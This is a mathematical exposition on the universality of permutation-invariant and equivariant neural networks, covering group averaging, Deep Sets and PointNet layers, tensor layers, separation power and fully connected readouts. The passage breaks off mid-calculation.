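A function f is invariant if f(gx) = f(x) for every g and x, which means it is constant on each orbit. The sum, the product and the maximum of n numbers are all invariant under S_n. A function is equivariant if f(gx) = g f(x), which means that transforming the input transforms the output in the same way. For example, subtracting the mean turns (1,2,6) into (−2,−1,3) and the reordered list (6,1,2) into (3,−2,−1), which is the same reordering of the first result. If the outputs are a different kind of object from the inputs, the group needs an action on each.

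### The best possible goal

Suppose a target f takes different values at two inputs in the same orbit. An invariant network has the same output at both, so its error at one of them is at least half the difference. For example, on the unit square, the target f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 is 1 at (1,0) and 0 at (0,1), so every function that ignores the order of the coordinates has an error of at least 1/2 at one of these points.

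For a finite group, this bound is exact. The midpoint of the largest and smallest values of f on the orbit of x is a continuous invariant function of x, and its error is half the largest spread of f on any orbit. For the target x_1 on the unit square, this function is (x_1 + x_2)/2. The error of the best invariant approximation is therefore zero only if f is invariant.

Equivariance also restricts the output at a single input. Swapping the first two entries of (1,1,2) leaves the list unchanged, so swapping the first two outputs must leave the output unchanged too. An equivariant network must therefore give equal entries equal outputs, whatever its width or depth.

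The natural counterpart of universality is therefore density in the continuous invariant functions, or in the continuous equivariant ones, on every compact set.

### Tied weights

The usual way to make a network equivariant is to make every layer equivariant. For groups that reorder coordinates, this restricts the affine maps but not the activation function σ, because applying σ to each coordinate and then reordering gives the same result as reordering first. This can fail for other transformations. For example, changing the sign of a nonzero number before applying the ReLU gives a different result from changing it afterwards.

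Consider an affine map from n numbers to n numbers, v ↦ Wv + t, that is equivariant under S_n. At v = 0 the output is t, so reordering t must leave it unchanged, and all its entries are equal. The weight from coordinate j to coordinate i must equal the weight from g(j) to g(i) for every reordering g. Some reordering takes any diagonal entry of W to any other diagonal entry, and some reordering takes any off-diagonal entry to any other. So W has one value on the diagonal and one value everywhere else, and the map has the form

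v ↦ a v + b (v_1 + … + v_n) **1** + c **1**,

where **1** is the list of n ones. The ith output is a v_i plus b times the sum of all the inputs plus c. The map has three free numbers, where an unrestricted one has n² + n, or 110 for n = 10. An invariant affine map to a single number is simpler still, because it can only multiply the sum by a constant and add another constant.

Manzil Zaheer and colleagues established this form in 2017 for their Deep Sets networks, as Pacini, Santin and colleagues (2025) recount in *On Universality Classes of Equivariant Networks*. The sum-pooling version of PointNet, a network for clouds of points in space, uses the same layers. We widen such a layer by giving it more features, each with its own n coordinates and its own a, b and c.

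The same reasoning works for any group that reorders coordinates. Ravanbakhsh (2020), in *Universal Equivariant Multilayer Perceptrons*, states the general rule that two weights must be equal whenever some member of the group takes the input and output coordinates of one to those of the other. For shifts around a circle, the weight from j to i depends only on i − j modulo n, which gives circular convolution with n free weights. The larger group S_n leaves only two free weights. Ravanbakhsh traces the idea to Minsky and Papert, who proved limits on the perceptron by using the fact that invariance forces weights to be equal.

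The proof of Pinkus's theorem does not work with tied weights because it needs a free choice of weight vectors. In the layer above, the ith unit of a feature has a + b in position i of its weight vector and b in every other position. With two inputs, this allows every weight vector. With three inputs, no unit can have the weight vector (1,2,3) or (1,−1,0), however many features the layer has. For three or more inputs, one hidden layer of this kind is not universal among invariant functions. A hidden layer with more units per feature can avoid the problem.

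### Averaging a network over the group

The simplest proof that equivariant networks can be universal takes an ordinary network and averages it. Yarotsky (2018), in *Universal approximations of invariant maps by neural networks*, gives it as follows. Let f be a continuous invariant target for a finite group G, let K be a compact set, and let ε > 0. Let K′ be the set of all gx with x in K and g in G. It is a union of finitely many compact sets, so it is compact. By Pinkus's theorem, some ordinary shallow network f_1 is within ε of f on K′. Now define

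F(x) = (1/|G|) Σ_g f_1(gx),

where |G| is the number of members of G and g runs through all of them.

F is invariant, because replacing x by hx turns the terms into f_1(ghx). As g runs through the group, so does gh, and only the order of the terms changes. To bound the error, note that f(x) = f(gx) for every g, so

F(x) − f(x) = (1/|G|) Σ_g [f_1(gx) − f(gx)].

For x in K, every gx lies in K′, so each bracket is at most ε in size, and their average, which is the error, is also at most ε.

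The larger set K′ is necessary because the average includes other orders of each list. If K contained only increasing lists, a network could be accurate on K and badly wrong on those other orders.

Averaging can also reduce the error. If the target is xy and f_1(x,y) = xy + 0.1(x − y), the error on the unit square is up to 0.1, but the average of f_1(x,y) and f_1(y,x) is exactly xy. Averaging does not change an error such as 0.1(x + y), which is the same for both orders of the inputs.

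For an equivariant target the average has to undo the transformation of the output:

F(x) = (1/|G|) Σ_g g⁻¹ f_1(gx).

The same steps show that F is equivariant and that its error is an average of the terms g⁻¹[f_1(gx) − f(gx)]. If the group only reorders the outputs, g⁻¹ does not change the size of the largest coordinate, so the error is again at most ε. Other linear actions can stretch the error. For example, (x,y) ↦ (2y, x/2) is its own inverse and can double the length of a vector. Yarotsky notes that the stretching factor has a maximum over the group, so starting with a smaller ε is enough. The proof also covers compact infinite groups, such as rotations, if an integral over the group replaces the sum.

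In practice, as Yarotsky observes, people often reduce the computation by training an ordinary network and then averaging its outputs over a random sample of transformations. By the argument above, the error is at most ε for any sample, because every f_1(gx) is within ε of f(x). Sampling loses only exact invariance, and the outputs for two orders of the same list still differ by at most 2ε.

### One coordinate for each member of the group

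The averaged network is itself a shallow network with tied weights. Averaging one hidden unit c σ(w·x + b) gives

(c/|G|) Σ_g σ(w·gx + b),

which is a sum of |G| hidden units with the same threshold and the same output weight. For S_3 and w = (1,2,3), these are six units, whose weight vectors are the six orders of (1,2,3).

We label the units by the members of the group, so that unit g computes σ(w·gx + b). If we replace the input x by hx, unit g computes σ(w·ghx + b), which is what unit gh computed before. Transforming the input therefore only permutes the units, so the hidden layer is equivariant. For any two units, exactly one member of the group takes the first to the second. This action of the group on a layer with one coordinate for each of its members is called the regular representation.

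This layer avoids the difficulty with Pinkus's proof because w can be any vector. The symmetry only determines the other |G| − 1 weight vectors once we have chosen w. For an equivariant target, we replace the number c with a vector y, and unit g gets the output weights g⁻¹y/|G|.

Ravanbakhsh proved in this way that shallow networks whose hidden layer consists of copies of the regular representation are universal among continuous equivariant functions and among continuous invariant functions. Pacini and colleagues state that, for continuous σ, these networks are universal exactly when σ is not a polynomial. If σ is a polynomial of degree k, the networks cannot approximate the invariant function (x_1 + … + x_n)^(k+1) to arbitrary accuracy, for the same reason as in Pinkus's theorem.

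For some groups the regular representation is no larger than the input. The n shifts around a circle need n hidden coordinates per feature, so a convolutional network with one hidden layer is universal among functions that are equivariant under these shifts. Ravanbakhsh extends this to every abelian group, where the order of composition does not matter. If such a group can move each hidden coordinate to every other and only the identity leaves them all in place, the hidden layer is regular. Yarotsky had already proved the convolutional case for images on a grid whose opposite edges join up. Surrounding an image with zeros extends the result to shifts that don't wrap around, as long as they are no longer than the image.

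The filters must be as large as the whole input, unlike those in practical convolutional networks. Yarotsky points out that a single convolutional layer cannot avoid this. An output that depends jointly on two distant pixels needs either a hidden unit connected to both or more layers to combine the information.

### The price of n! coordinates

For S_n, one hidden feature of the regular representation has n! coordinates, which is 6 for n = 3, 3,628,800 for n = 10, and about 2.4 × 10^18 for n = 20. Computing them all becomes impossible as n grows, even though the number of free parameters stays small. In an invariant network with n = 10, each feature has 12 parameters (ten weights, a threshold and an output weight).

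If an ordinary network with r hidden units approximates an invariant target to within ε, then the averaged network built from it does so with r features. Mhaskar's bound of order r^(−m/n) for targets with m bounded derivatives therefore still holds, with r as the number of features. But each feature takes n! times as much computation as a single hidden unit.

Many of these units can coincide. If w = (1,0,…,0), the n! reorderings give only n different weight vectors, and if w has two ones and the rest zeros, they give n(n − 1)/2, or 45 for n = 10. The Deep Sets layer uses exactly the weight vectors in which all entries but one are equal, so each has at most n different orders. This makes the layer small, but the averaging proof depends on choosing w freely, which the layer does not allow.

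### Tensor layers

Another kind of hidden layer has one coordinate for each pair, triple or longer tuple of positions, and a reordering applies to every position in the tuple at once. A layer of order D has n^D coordinates, so a layer of order 1 is a list of n numbers and a layer of order 2 is an n × n table.

The number of free weights does not depend on n once n is large enough. A layer that maps a list to a table, for example, has five free weights, because the weight from position k to entry (i,j) depends only on which of i, j and k are equal: all three, exactly two (in three ways), or none. A layer that maps one table to another has 15.

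Haggai Maron and colleagues proved in 2019 that, for any group that reorders n coordinates, networks with several such layers are universal among invariant functions if the layers have order at least n(n − 1)/2. Ravanbakhsh, who reports this result, proved universality with a lower order and only one hidden layer, for equivariant as well as invariant functions.

The proof relies on finding a copy of the regular representation inside the tensor. For S_n, the coordinates indexed by the n! tuples that list all n positions without repetition form one, because exactly one reordering takes any of these tuples to any other. The output weights on all other coordinates can be zero, so order n is enough. Order n − 1 is also enough, because n − 1 different positions determine the last one.

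For other groups, suppose that the group can move any position to any other and that only the identity fixes every position. Let H be the subgroup that fixes the first position of a tuple. If H contains more than the identity, we can add a position that some member of H moves. The subgroup that fixes both positions is then smaller than H, so it has at most half as many members. Repeating this step until only the identity remains shows that an order D greater than log₂|H| is enough. (The printed theorem also allows D equal to log₂|H|, but this fails for S_3, where D would be 1 and a layer with three coordinates cannot contain an orbit of six.) Since H has at most (n − 1)! members, the required order is always below n log₂ n.

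The table gives the sizes for n = 10. The order in each of the last two rows is enough for every group the theorem covers, including S_10.

| Hidden layer | Order | Coordinates per feature |
|---|---|---|
| Regular representation of S_10 | none | 3,628,800 |
| Tensor, Ravanbakhsh's order for S_10 | 10 | 10^10 |
| Tensor, Ravanbakhsh's general order | 19 | 10^19 |
| Tensor, order of Maron and colleagues | 45 | 10^45 |

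So even the smallest of these tensors is larger than the regular representation it contains. Pacini, Petrache and colleagues (2025), in *On Universality of Deep Equivariant Networks*, consider both kinds of hidden layer too large for practical use.

### Networks built from invariant polynomials

Yarotsky avoids the factor n! with a different construction, which starts from functions that are already invariant. For n numbers, these are the power sums

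p_k(x) = x_1^k + … + x_n^k, for k = 1, …, n.

Every polynomial that is invariant under reordering is a polynomial in p_1, …, p_n. For example,

x_1x_2x_3 = (p_1³ − 3p_1p_2 + 2p_3)/6.

For the numbers 1, 2 and 3, the power sums are 6, 14 and 36, and the formula gives (216 − 252 + 72)/6 = 6.

To approximate a continuous invariant target, we can first approximate it by an ordinary polynomial and then average that polynomial over the group. The average is an invariant polynomial, so it equals q(p_1, …, p_n) for some polynomial q. An ordinary shallow network whose inputs are the n power sums can then approximate q, because the power sums of the points in a compact set also form a compact set. The average over n! reorderings appears only in the proof, so it adds nothing to the size of the network.

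The power sums themselves still need to come from hidden units. Since p_k adds up the same function t^k of each number, one-input networks can replace the powers. The result is a network with two hidden layers:

F(x) = Σ_t c_t σ( Σ_q w_qt Σ_i σ(b_q x_i + e_q) + h_t ).

The network applies the same first-layer units to each number separately, adds each unit's outputs over all the numbers, and feeds these sums into an ordinary hidden layer. Reordering the numbers doesn't change the sums, so the output is exactly invariant.

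If each item in the set is a vector with M entries, such as a point in space, the construction first forms weighted sums of the M entries. Hermann Weyl proved that power sums of these weighted sums still generate all the invariant polynomials. With T_1 units in the outer layer and T_2 in the inner one, the network takes on the order of T_1 n(M + T_2) operations, by Yarotsky's count. For ten points in space and T_1 = T_2 = 100, this is about 100,000, whereas averaging 100 ordinary hidden units over S_10 takes 363 million units. The two networks may differ in accuracy, since the theorem does not bound T_1 or T_2. A network built exactly as in the proof would also have to approximate powers up to t^n in its first layer, which can require very large output weights.

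For other compact groups acting linearly on finitely many coordinates, David Hilbert's finiteness theorem guarantees that finitely many invariant polynomials generate all the others, so networks that take these polynomials as inputs are universal among invariant functions. But the theorem doesn't give a convenient list of them, and Yarotsky warns that such a list is generally hard to find and can grow rapidly with the number of coordinates. Small explicit lists are relatively difficult to find even for abelian groups, where one convolutional hidden layer is enough.

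For an equivariant target, the ith output can depend on x_i differently from the other numbers, but it must treat those others alike, so the approximating polynomials combine powers of x_i with the power sums. For example, the squared deviation from the mean is x_i² − 2x_i p_1/n + p_1²/n². Yarotsky's general construction multiplies a finite list of equivariant polynomials by the outputs of invariant hidden units, an operation that ordinary MLPs don't include.

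### More general symmetries

Several theorems from 2026 extend the averaging proof to other structures. In *Foundations of Equivariant Deep Learning*, Maruyama (2026) attaches a list of features to each member of a finite partially ordered set, such as the vertices and edges of a graph, with each vertex placed below its edges. A finite group permutes the members while preserving their order, and may also transform the features linearly. Since applying σ to each coordinate may not commute with these transformations, Maruyama averages small MLPs over the subgroup that fixes each member. If σ is continuous and not a polynomial, the resulting networks can approximate any continuous equivariant function arbitrarily well on compact sets that the group maps to themselves.

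This theorem also assumes that each layer can connect every member of the set to every other. If layers connect only neighbours, each layer carries information just one step, so on a chain of five members the first output can depend on the fifth input only after four layers. If the first output should copy the fifth input and inputs lie between 0 and 1, a network with fewer layers has an error of at least 1/2. Maruyama proves that enough layers restore universality if the features also record which member each piece of information came from.

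Mašulović (2026), in *Coalgebras for categorical deep learning*, asks which properties of a group the proof uses. The averaging formula lists all the transformed copies gx of an input, applies the network to each, and combines the results linearly. In the more general theorem, another linear way of producing the list can replace the group. The main assumption is that some linear map compatible with the structure recovers an output from its own list. For a finite group, the average of the terms g⁻¹y_g is such a map. The activation function must again be continuous and not a polynomial. Each generalised hidden unit for a finite group is a vector with |G| entries, so the network is the same size as before.

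Polynomial nonlinearities can be enough if the depth is unlimited. Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Secant dimensions and bilinear decomposition widths for finite Heisenberg groups*, consider the group of 3 × 3 matrices with ones on the diagonal, zeros below it and entries from a finite field with q elements above it. Instead of applying an activation function, their networks multiply features coordinate by coordinate and take complex conjugates. With enough layers, these operations produce every equivariant polynomial exactly, and averaging an approximating polynomial over the group then proves universality. The group has q³ members, but its regular representation splits into q parts with q² coordinates each. The networks can work with these parts separately, so for q = 3 a feature has 9 coordinates instead of 27.

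## Can a symmetric network tell all inputs apart and still fail to be universal?

Yes, a Deep Sets network with one hidden layer can give different outputs to any two lists of numbers that are not reorderings of each other, but its error in approximating the largest of four numbers stays above a fixed bound no matter how many features it has. Researchers often judge symmetric networks by which inputs they can distinguish, and this test can overestimate what a network can approximate.

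### Separation power

A family of functions separates two inputs if some member takes different values at them. Otherwise, the family identifies them. Pacini, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Separation Power of Equivariant Neural Networks*, describe a family's separation power, meaning which pairs it separates, by the set ρ of all pairs it identifies.

For an invariant network, ρ contains every pair of inputs in the same orbit, but it may also contain other pairs. Suppose a shift-invariant convolutional network has three inputs arranged in a circle, filters of width 1, and an output that sums the hidden coordinates. Each hidden coordinate depends on only one input, so the network gives (1,2,3) and (1,3,2) the same output, although no shift turns one into the other.

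Extra width cannot remove such a limitation. If every network in a family has equal outputs at two inputs, so does every limit of these networks. The family can therefore approximate, at best, all continuous functions that take equal values at the two inputs of each pair in ρ. It is separation-constrained universal if it achieves this. Its universality class, the set of all continuous functions it can approximate with unlimited width, is then as large as its separation power allows.

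If a shallow network with inputs x and y has only weight vectors that are multiples of (1,1), it gives the same output for any two inputs with the same x + y. By Pinkus's theorem it can approximate every continuous function of x + y, so it is separation-constrained universal. If each hidden unit instead receives only one of the inputs, the network separates any two points, because they differ in x or in y, but it cannot approximate xy. So separating all inputs is not enough for universality, even without any symmetry.

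Separation power also doesn't depend on some choices that matter for approximation. Pacini, Dong and colleagues proved that, for a given architecture, all continuous nonpolynomial activation functions give the same separation power, which is the greatest possible. The number of features in a hidden layer makes no difference either. With one hidden layer, this is because a wider network is a sum of single-feature networks, and if every single-feature network gives two inputs the same output, so does every such sum.

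With a polynomial σ, the network can even fail to tell inputs apart. For example, with width-1 filters and σ(t) = t², the output depends only on the sum of the numbers and the sum of their squares. These sums are 6 and 18 for both (0,3,3) and (1,1,4), so the network gives both lists the same output.

### Why the Stone–Weierstrass theorem does not help

By the Stone–Weierstrass theorem, separation is enough for universality if the functions form an algebra. *If you can distinguish, you can express* (Blum-Smith, Brugman and colleagues, 2025) treats the theorem as a leading example of the principle in its title. The theorem also holds for invariant functions, with orbits in place of points. But symmetric networks may not form an algebra, because the product of two of them may not be a network of the same kind.

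Hornik and colleagues avoided this problem for ordinary networks by using cosines. With width-1 filters, the identity for a product of two cosines gives

Σ_i cos(ax_i) · Σ_j cos(bx_j) = ½ Σ_i Σ_j [cos(ax_i + bx_j) + cos(ax_i − bx_j)].

The terms with i ≠ j need hidden units connected to two different inputs, with a separate weight for each. A layer with width-1 filters has no such units. With three or more inputs, the Deep Sets layer cannot produce these terms either, because all inputs except one must share a weight.

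With the regular representation, products of features are sums of features, so the Stone–Weierstrass theorem applies. The features have the form Σ_g cos(w·gx), where w is any vector and g runs through the group. The product of two features with weight vectors w and v is a sum of terms cos(w·gx) cos(v·hx), where g and h each run through the group. We can write h = kg and collect the terms with the same k. The product identity for cosines then turns each collection into two features, whose weight vectors are w plus or minus a reordered copy of v.

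A similar difficulty arises for models that accept lists, graphs or point clouds of any size. In *Any-Dimensional Invariant Universality*, Yao, Levin and Díaz (2026) look for models that are continuous in a suitable sense and form an algebra that separates points. They find that many existing architectures lack one or both properties.

### Three networks with the same separation power

In *On Universality Classes of Equivariant Networks*, Pacini and colleagues compare three networks whose outputs stay the same however their n input numbers are reordered. Each has one hidden layer, a continuous nonpolynomial σ and an unlimited number of features. The output layer adds up the coordinates of each feature and then takes a weighted sum of these totals. In the table, s is the sum x_1 + … + x_n.

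| Hidden layer | Coordinates of one feature | Form of the whole network |
|---|---|---|
| Width-1 convolution | σ(ax_i + c) for each i | Σ_i f(x_i) |
| PointNet | σ(ax_i + bs + c) for each i | Σ_i f(x_i, s) |
| Regular representation | σ(w·gx + c) for each reordering g | Σ_g f(gx) |

PointNet here means the sum-pooling version, with Deep Sets layers. We get the last column by changing the order of summation. If we sum over the features first, each position i contributes the output of an ordinary shallow network f, applied to the numbers it receives, and f is the same for every position because the weights are tied. By Pinkus's theorem, f can approximate any continuous function of one, two or n variables respectively. The three universality classes therefore consist of the sums in the last column, with any continuous f, and their limits.

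Each class contains the one before it, because f may ignore s, and the third contains every continuous invariant function. All three have the same separation power. No invariant network can separate two reorderings of the same list. If two lists are not reorderings of each other, some number γ occurs more often in one than in the other. If f is 1 at γ and 0 at every other number in the two lists, then Σ f(x_i) counts how often γ occurs, so even the smallest class separates the lists.

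Pacini and colleagues proved that for n > 2 each of the three classes is strictly smaller than the next, even though all three have the same separation power. Separation power therefore does not determine what a network can approximate, and only the regular representation gives separation-constrained universality. For n = 2, the PointNet layer already allows every weight vector, and the last two classes coincide.

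### Membership as a set of differential equations

Pacini and colleagues compare the classes by describing each one with differential equations. Let L_i be the set of weight vectors that the layer allows at hidden coordinate i, and let e_i be the vector with 1 in position i and 0 elsewhere. For width-1 convolution, L_i consists of the multiples of e_i. For PointNet, it consists of the vectors ae_i + b**1**, where **1** is the vector of n ones. For the regular representation, it contains every vector.

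Their Theorem 13 states that a continuous invariant function F belongs to the universality class if and only if P(D)F = 0 for every polynomial P that vanishes on all the sets L_i. As with ridge functions, the equation holds in the integrated sense, so F need not be differentiable. For the regular representation, only the zero polynomial vanishes on every vector, so there are no equations to satisfy and the class contains all continuous invariant functions.

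The proof first ignores the symmetry. For PointNet, this means allowing sums

f_1(x_1, s) + … + f_n(x_n, s)

with a different function at each position. These are sums of generalised ridge functions, and the criterion of Lin and Pinkus says that their limits are exactly the continuous functions that satisfy the equations. Since the symmetric networks are among these sums, every function they can approximate satisfies the equations too.

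For the converse, suppose that an invariant function F satisfies the equations. By the criterion, some sum Σ f_i(x_i, s), in which the functions f_i may differ, is close to F on a compact set that is unchanged by reordering. As in Yarotsky's proof, averaging this sum over all reorderings of the input does not increase the error. Each f_i is applied to each coordinate equally often, so the averaging replaces every f_i with the mean f = (f_1 + … + f_n)/n. The symmetric network can approximate the resulting sum, Σ f(x_i, s).

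This argument also shows that the network fails because each position allows only a small set of weight vectors. Using the same f at every position does not limit the network when the target is invariant.

Finding every polynomial that vanishes on the sets L_i can be difficult, but we need only one to show that a function lies outside the class. Theorem 14 constructs suitable polynomials as products of linear factors. For each position i, we choose a direction c_i perpendicular to all the vectors in L_i. Moving the input in this direction does not change what position i receives, so the derivative of its term along c_i is zero. Taking the derivatives along c_1, …, c_n one after another therefore reduces the whole sum to zero, and any function for which the result is not zero lies outside the class.

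### What width-1 convolution cannot approximate

For width-1 convolution, ∂_2 annihilates f(x_1), ∂_3 annihilates f(x_2), and so on, ending with ∂_1, which annihilates f(x_n). The product of these derivatives therefore annihilates every sum Σ f(x_i). But applied to (x_1 + … + x_n)^n it gives n!, so this function is outside the class for every n > 1. PointNet represents the function exactly, with f(t, s) = s^n/n, so the width-1 convolution class is strictly smaller than the PointNet class.

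The case of two numbers shows what goes wrong. Every function F(x_1, x_2) = f(x_1) + f(x_2) satisfies

F(0,0) − 2F(0,1) + F(1,1) = 0.

The network can give these three inputs three different outputs, but its output at (0,1) must be the mean of the other two. The sum of the other two outputs minus twice the output at (0,1) is therefore 0. For (x_1 + x_2)², the correct values are 0, 1 and 4, so the same expression equals 0 + 4 − 2 = 2. The absolute values of the coefficients 1, −2 and 1 add up to 4, so the network's error is at least 2/4 = 1/2 at one of the three inputs.

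### What a shallow PointNet cannot approximate: four numbers

In a PointNet, position i receives x_i and s. A direction changes neither of these if its ith entry is 0 and its entries add up to 0. For n = 4, Pacini and colleagues choose these directions:

- e_2 − e_4, which annihilates f(x_1, s)
- e_3 − e_4, which annihilates f(x_2, s)
- e_4 − e_2, which annihilates f(x_3, s)
- e_1 − e_2, which annihilates f(x_4, s)

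The derivative along e_2 − e_4 is ∂_2 − ∂_4, and the others work in the same way. Taking the four derivatives of x_1x_2x_3x_4 in this order gives

x_1x_3(x_4 − x_2), then x_1(x_4 − x_2 − x_3), then 2x_1, and finally 2.

Because the result is not zero, a shallow PointNet cannot approximate the product of four numbers to arbitrary accuracy. For the product of n numbers with n > 4, a similar choice of directions also gives 2.

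For four numbers, two derivatives are already enough. The derivative along e_1 − e_2 annihilates the terms for positions 3 and 4, and the derivative along e_3 − e_4 annihilates the terms for positions 1 and 2. Together they turn the product into (x_1 − x_2)(x_3 − x_4), which is not zero everywhere. Replacing these derivatives with differences gives a condition that every shallow PointNet F satisfies:

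F(0,0,2,2) − 2F(0,1,1,2) + F(1,1,1,1) = 0.

All three lists sum to 4, so f(t, 4) depends only on t and can be written g(t). The first list contributes 2g(0) + 2g(2), the second subtracts 2g(0) + 4g(1) + 2g(2), and the third adds 4g(1), so the total is zero. Again the network can separate the three lists, but its output for the second must be the mean of its outputs for the other two.

The table applies this condition to four targets, for inputs between 0 and 2. The last column gives a quarter of the amount by which each target violates the condition.

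| Target | (0,0,2,2) | (0,1,1,2) | (1,1,1,1) | Error is at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Standard deviation | 1 | 0.707 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Largest number | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Product | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |

The class contains the variance, because it equals Σ x_i²/4 − s²/16, but not its square root, the standard deviation. The variance determines the standard deviation, but a network with one hidden layer cannot apply another nonlinear function to the sum that forms its output.

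For n > 4, we can append n − 4 ones to each list. The condition still holds, and the product still has the values 0, 0 and 1, so the error is again at least 1/4.

Tests on binary data would not reveal the problem. If every input is 0 or 1, the sum s is the number of ones, which determines the list up to reordering. So every invariant function of the list has the form h(s), and choosing f(t, s) = h(s)/n gives it exactly.

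Newton's identities give an algebraic explanation. In terms of the power sums p_k, with p_1 = s,

x_1x_2x_3x_4 = (s⁴ − 6s²p_2 + 3p_2² + 8sp_3 − 6p_4)/24.

A shallow PointNet can produce any power of s multiplied by one power sum, since s^k p_m = Σ_i s^k x_i^m. Only the term p_2² does not have this form, because it is a product of two sums over the positions.

### What a shallow PointNet cannot approximate: three numbers

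With three numbers the class is still too small, but the product is no longer a counterexample. Pacini and colleagues introduce their proof by naming x_1 ⋯ x_n as the function that a shallow PointNet cannot approximate, and then treat n = 3 separately with a different function. They have to, because the earlier formula for x_1x_2x_3, (s³ − 3sp_2 + 2p_3)/6, has the form Σ f(x_i, s) with

f(t, s) = s³/18 − st²/2 + t³/3.

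The argument with two derivatives needs two separate pairs of positions, and three positions do not provide them. For n = 3, the polynomials that vanish on L_1, L_2 and L_3 are exactly the multiples of (a_2 − a_3)(a_3 − a_1)(a_1 − a_2). By Theorem 13, a continuous invariant function F of three numbers therefore belongs to the class if and only if it satisfies one equation:

(∂_2 − ∂_3)(∂_3 − ∂_1)(∂_1 − ∂_2)F = 0.

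The product x_1x_2x_3 satisfies it. Its square does not, because the left side is then

4(x_1 − x_2)(x_2 − x_3)(x_1 − x_3),

which is nonzero whenever the three numbers are different. So the class contains a function but not its square, which shows directly that it is not an algebra.

No polynomial of lower degree could serve as a counterexample. Swapping two of the numbers leaves an invariant F unchanged but reverses the sign of the operator, so the left side of the equation changes sign and must be zero whenever two of the numbers are equal. Any polynomial with this property is a multiple of (x_1 − x_2)(x_2 − x_3)(x_1 − x_3), which has degree 3. But if F is a polynomial of degree at most 5, taking three derivatives leaves a degree of at most 2, so the left side is zero everywhere and F belongs to the class.

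The counterexamples of Pacini and colleagues have a higher degree. Their Theorem 15 starts from a monomial whose exponents are far apart, such as x_1⁴x_2⁸x_3¹², and adds up its six reorderings. Three derivatives lower the exponents too little for terms from different reorderings to cancel, so one nonzero coefficient in the derivative of a single monomial shows that the derivative of the sum is nonzero. In this example, the coefficient of x_1²x_2⁷x_3¹² is −4·3·8 = −96. This method is less direct for three numbers, but it also applies to other groups and hidden layers, as long as the layers allow every equivariant affine map.

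As with four numbers, a condition on a few lists makes the failure concrete. Every shallow PointNet with three inputs satisfies

F(0,3,3) + F(1,1,4) + F(2,2,2) = F(0,2,4) + 2F(1,2,3),

because all the lists have the sum 6 and both sides contain the same nine numbers. For (x_1x_2x_3)², the left side is 80 and the right side is 72. The coefficients have total size 6, so the error is at least 4/3 at one of the five lists. For the largest number, the two sides are 9 and 10, and the error is at least 1/6.

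### How far the result reaches

In ordinary networks with a continuous nonpolynomial σ, one hidden layer is enough for universality, so more layers do not enlarge the universality class. For a permutation-invariant network with one hidden layer, the class depends on the kind of layer, and the layers used in practice can be too restrictive. The full Deep Sets and PointNet architectures, however, have more layers and can approximate every continuous invariant function, as Nimrod Segol and Yaron Lipman note in *On Universal Equivariant Set Networks* (2019).

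Shallow PointNets with n outputs that are equivariant under reordering also fail to be universal. If these networks could approximate every continuous equivariant function, they could approximate the function whose outputs all equal the largest input. The mean of a network's n outputs would then approximate the largest input at least as accurately. But this mean is itself a shallow invariant PointNet, and we have just found a lower bound on the error of such networks.

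Separation power is even less informative about universality for equivariant networks. In *On Universality of Deep Equivariant Networks*, Pacini and colleagues consider width-1 convolutions whose outputs are (f(x_1), …, f(x_n)). These networks can approximate the identity, so they separate any two different lists, including reorderings of the same list. But at any depth, each output entry depends only on the corresponding input entry, so the networks cannot subtract the mean from a list.

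The theorems about universality classes cover finite groups that permute the coordinates of each layer, and activation functions that act on each coordinate separately. They do not cover continuous rotations or networks that multiply coordinates together. Theorem 13 applies only to networks with one hidden layer. With a second hidden layer, the output is no longer a sum of functions that each depend on a few fixed combinations of the inputs, so the criterion for ridge functions does not apply.

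## Which changes make a symmetric network universal again?

The simplest change is to apply an ordinary MLP to the sums that an invariant network takes over its coordinates. The network can then approximate every continuous function that takes equal values on inputs the network cannot separate. Equivariant networks need a similar extra layer and a finer measure of separation. Using a different kind of hidden layer also works for cyclic shifts, but for permutations it results in n! coordinates again.

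### A fully connected readout

An invariant network with one hidden layer adds up the coordinates of each feature and outputs a weighted sum of these totals, F_1(x), …, F_h(x). Suppose we instead feed the totals into an ordinary shallow network η. This η is a fully connected readout, meaning that each of its hidden units receives every total and none of its weights are tied. The output η(F_1(x), …, F_h(x)) is still invariant because the totals are. With width-1 convolution in the first layer, this is the network with two hidden layers that Yarotsky built from power sums.

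In *On Universality of Deep Equivariant Networks*, Pacini and colleagues prove that a fully connected readout gives separation-constrained universality (Theorem 1). The symmetric part can have any number of layers, as long as a finite group permutes the coordinates of each layer and σ is continuous and not a polynomial. In 2023, Chaitanya Joshi and colleagues had already proved the case in which the symmetric part separates all orbits.

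For the proof, let ρ be the set of pairs of inputs that the network cannot separate. Adding the readout does not change ρ, because the readout cannot separate inputs that have the same totals, and it can approximate any single total, so it still separates inputs whose totals differ. Every function that the network can approximate therefore takes equal values on each pair in ρ. We have to show that the network can approximate all continuous functions with this property.

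We first choose a countable list f_1, f_2, … of networks without a readout that together separate every pair of inputs outside ρ. Networks with rational weights are enough. The output depends continuously on the weights, so if some network separates two inputs, a network with nearby rational weights does too.

The functions η(f_1, …, f_h), for any h and any continuous function η of h variables, form an algebra, since their sums and products have the same form. They include the constants and separate every pair outside ρ. If we treat inputs related by ρ as a single point, the Stone–Weierstrass theorem shows that these functions approximate every continuous function that respects ρ.

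Next, we replace η by a shallow network. When x ranges over a compact set, so does the list of values f_1(x), …, f_h(x), and Pinkus's theorem therefore lets us make the error arbitrarily small. Finally, we place the networks f_1, …, f_h side by side, with zero weights between them, and they become the totals of a single wider network.

The symmetric networks were not universal because they did not form an algebra. The readout solves this because an ordinary shallow network can approximate the product of two totals, as the four softplus units did for xy. Width-1 convolution, PointNet and the regular representation have the same separation power, so with a readout, each can approximate every continuous function that is invariant under reordering.

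A readout cannot separate two input lists if the layers before it give both the same values. Suppose a shift-invariant network has six inputs in a circle, one convolutional layer with filters of width 2, and a readout that receives each filter's total over the circle. Each total depends only on which pairs of neighbours occur and how often. The lists (0,0,1,0,1,1) and (0,0,1,1,0,1) are not shifts of each other, but around the circle both contain the pairs 00 and 11 once and the pairs 01 and 10 twice. The network therefore gives them the same output, whatever the readout. Filters of width 3 also fail to separate these lists, but filters of width 4 can.

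### The product of four numbers

The product of four numbers shows what the readout adds. Recall that, in terms of the power sums p_k,

x_1x_2x_3x_4 = (p_1⁴ − 6p_1²p_2 + 3p_2² + 8p_1p_3 − 6p_4)/24.

For the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4, the power sums are 10, 30, 100 and 354, and the formula gives

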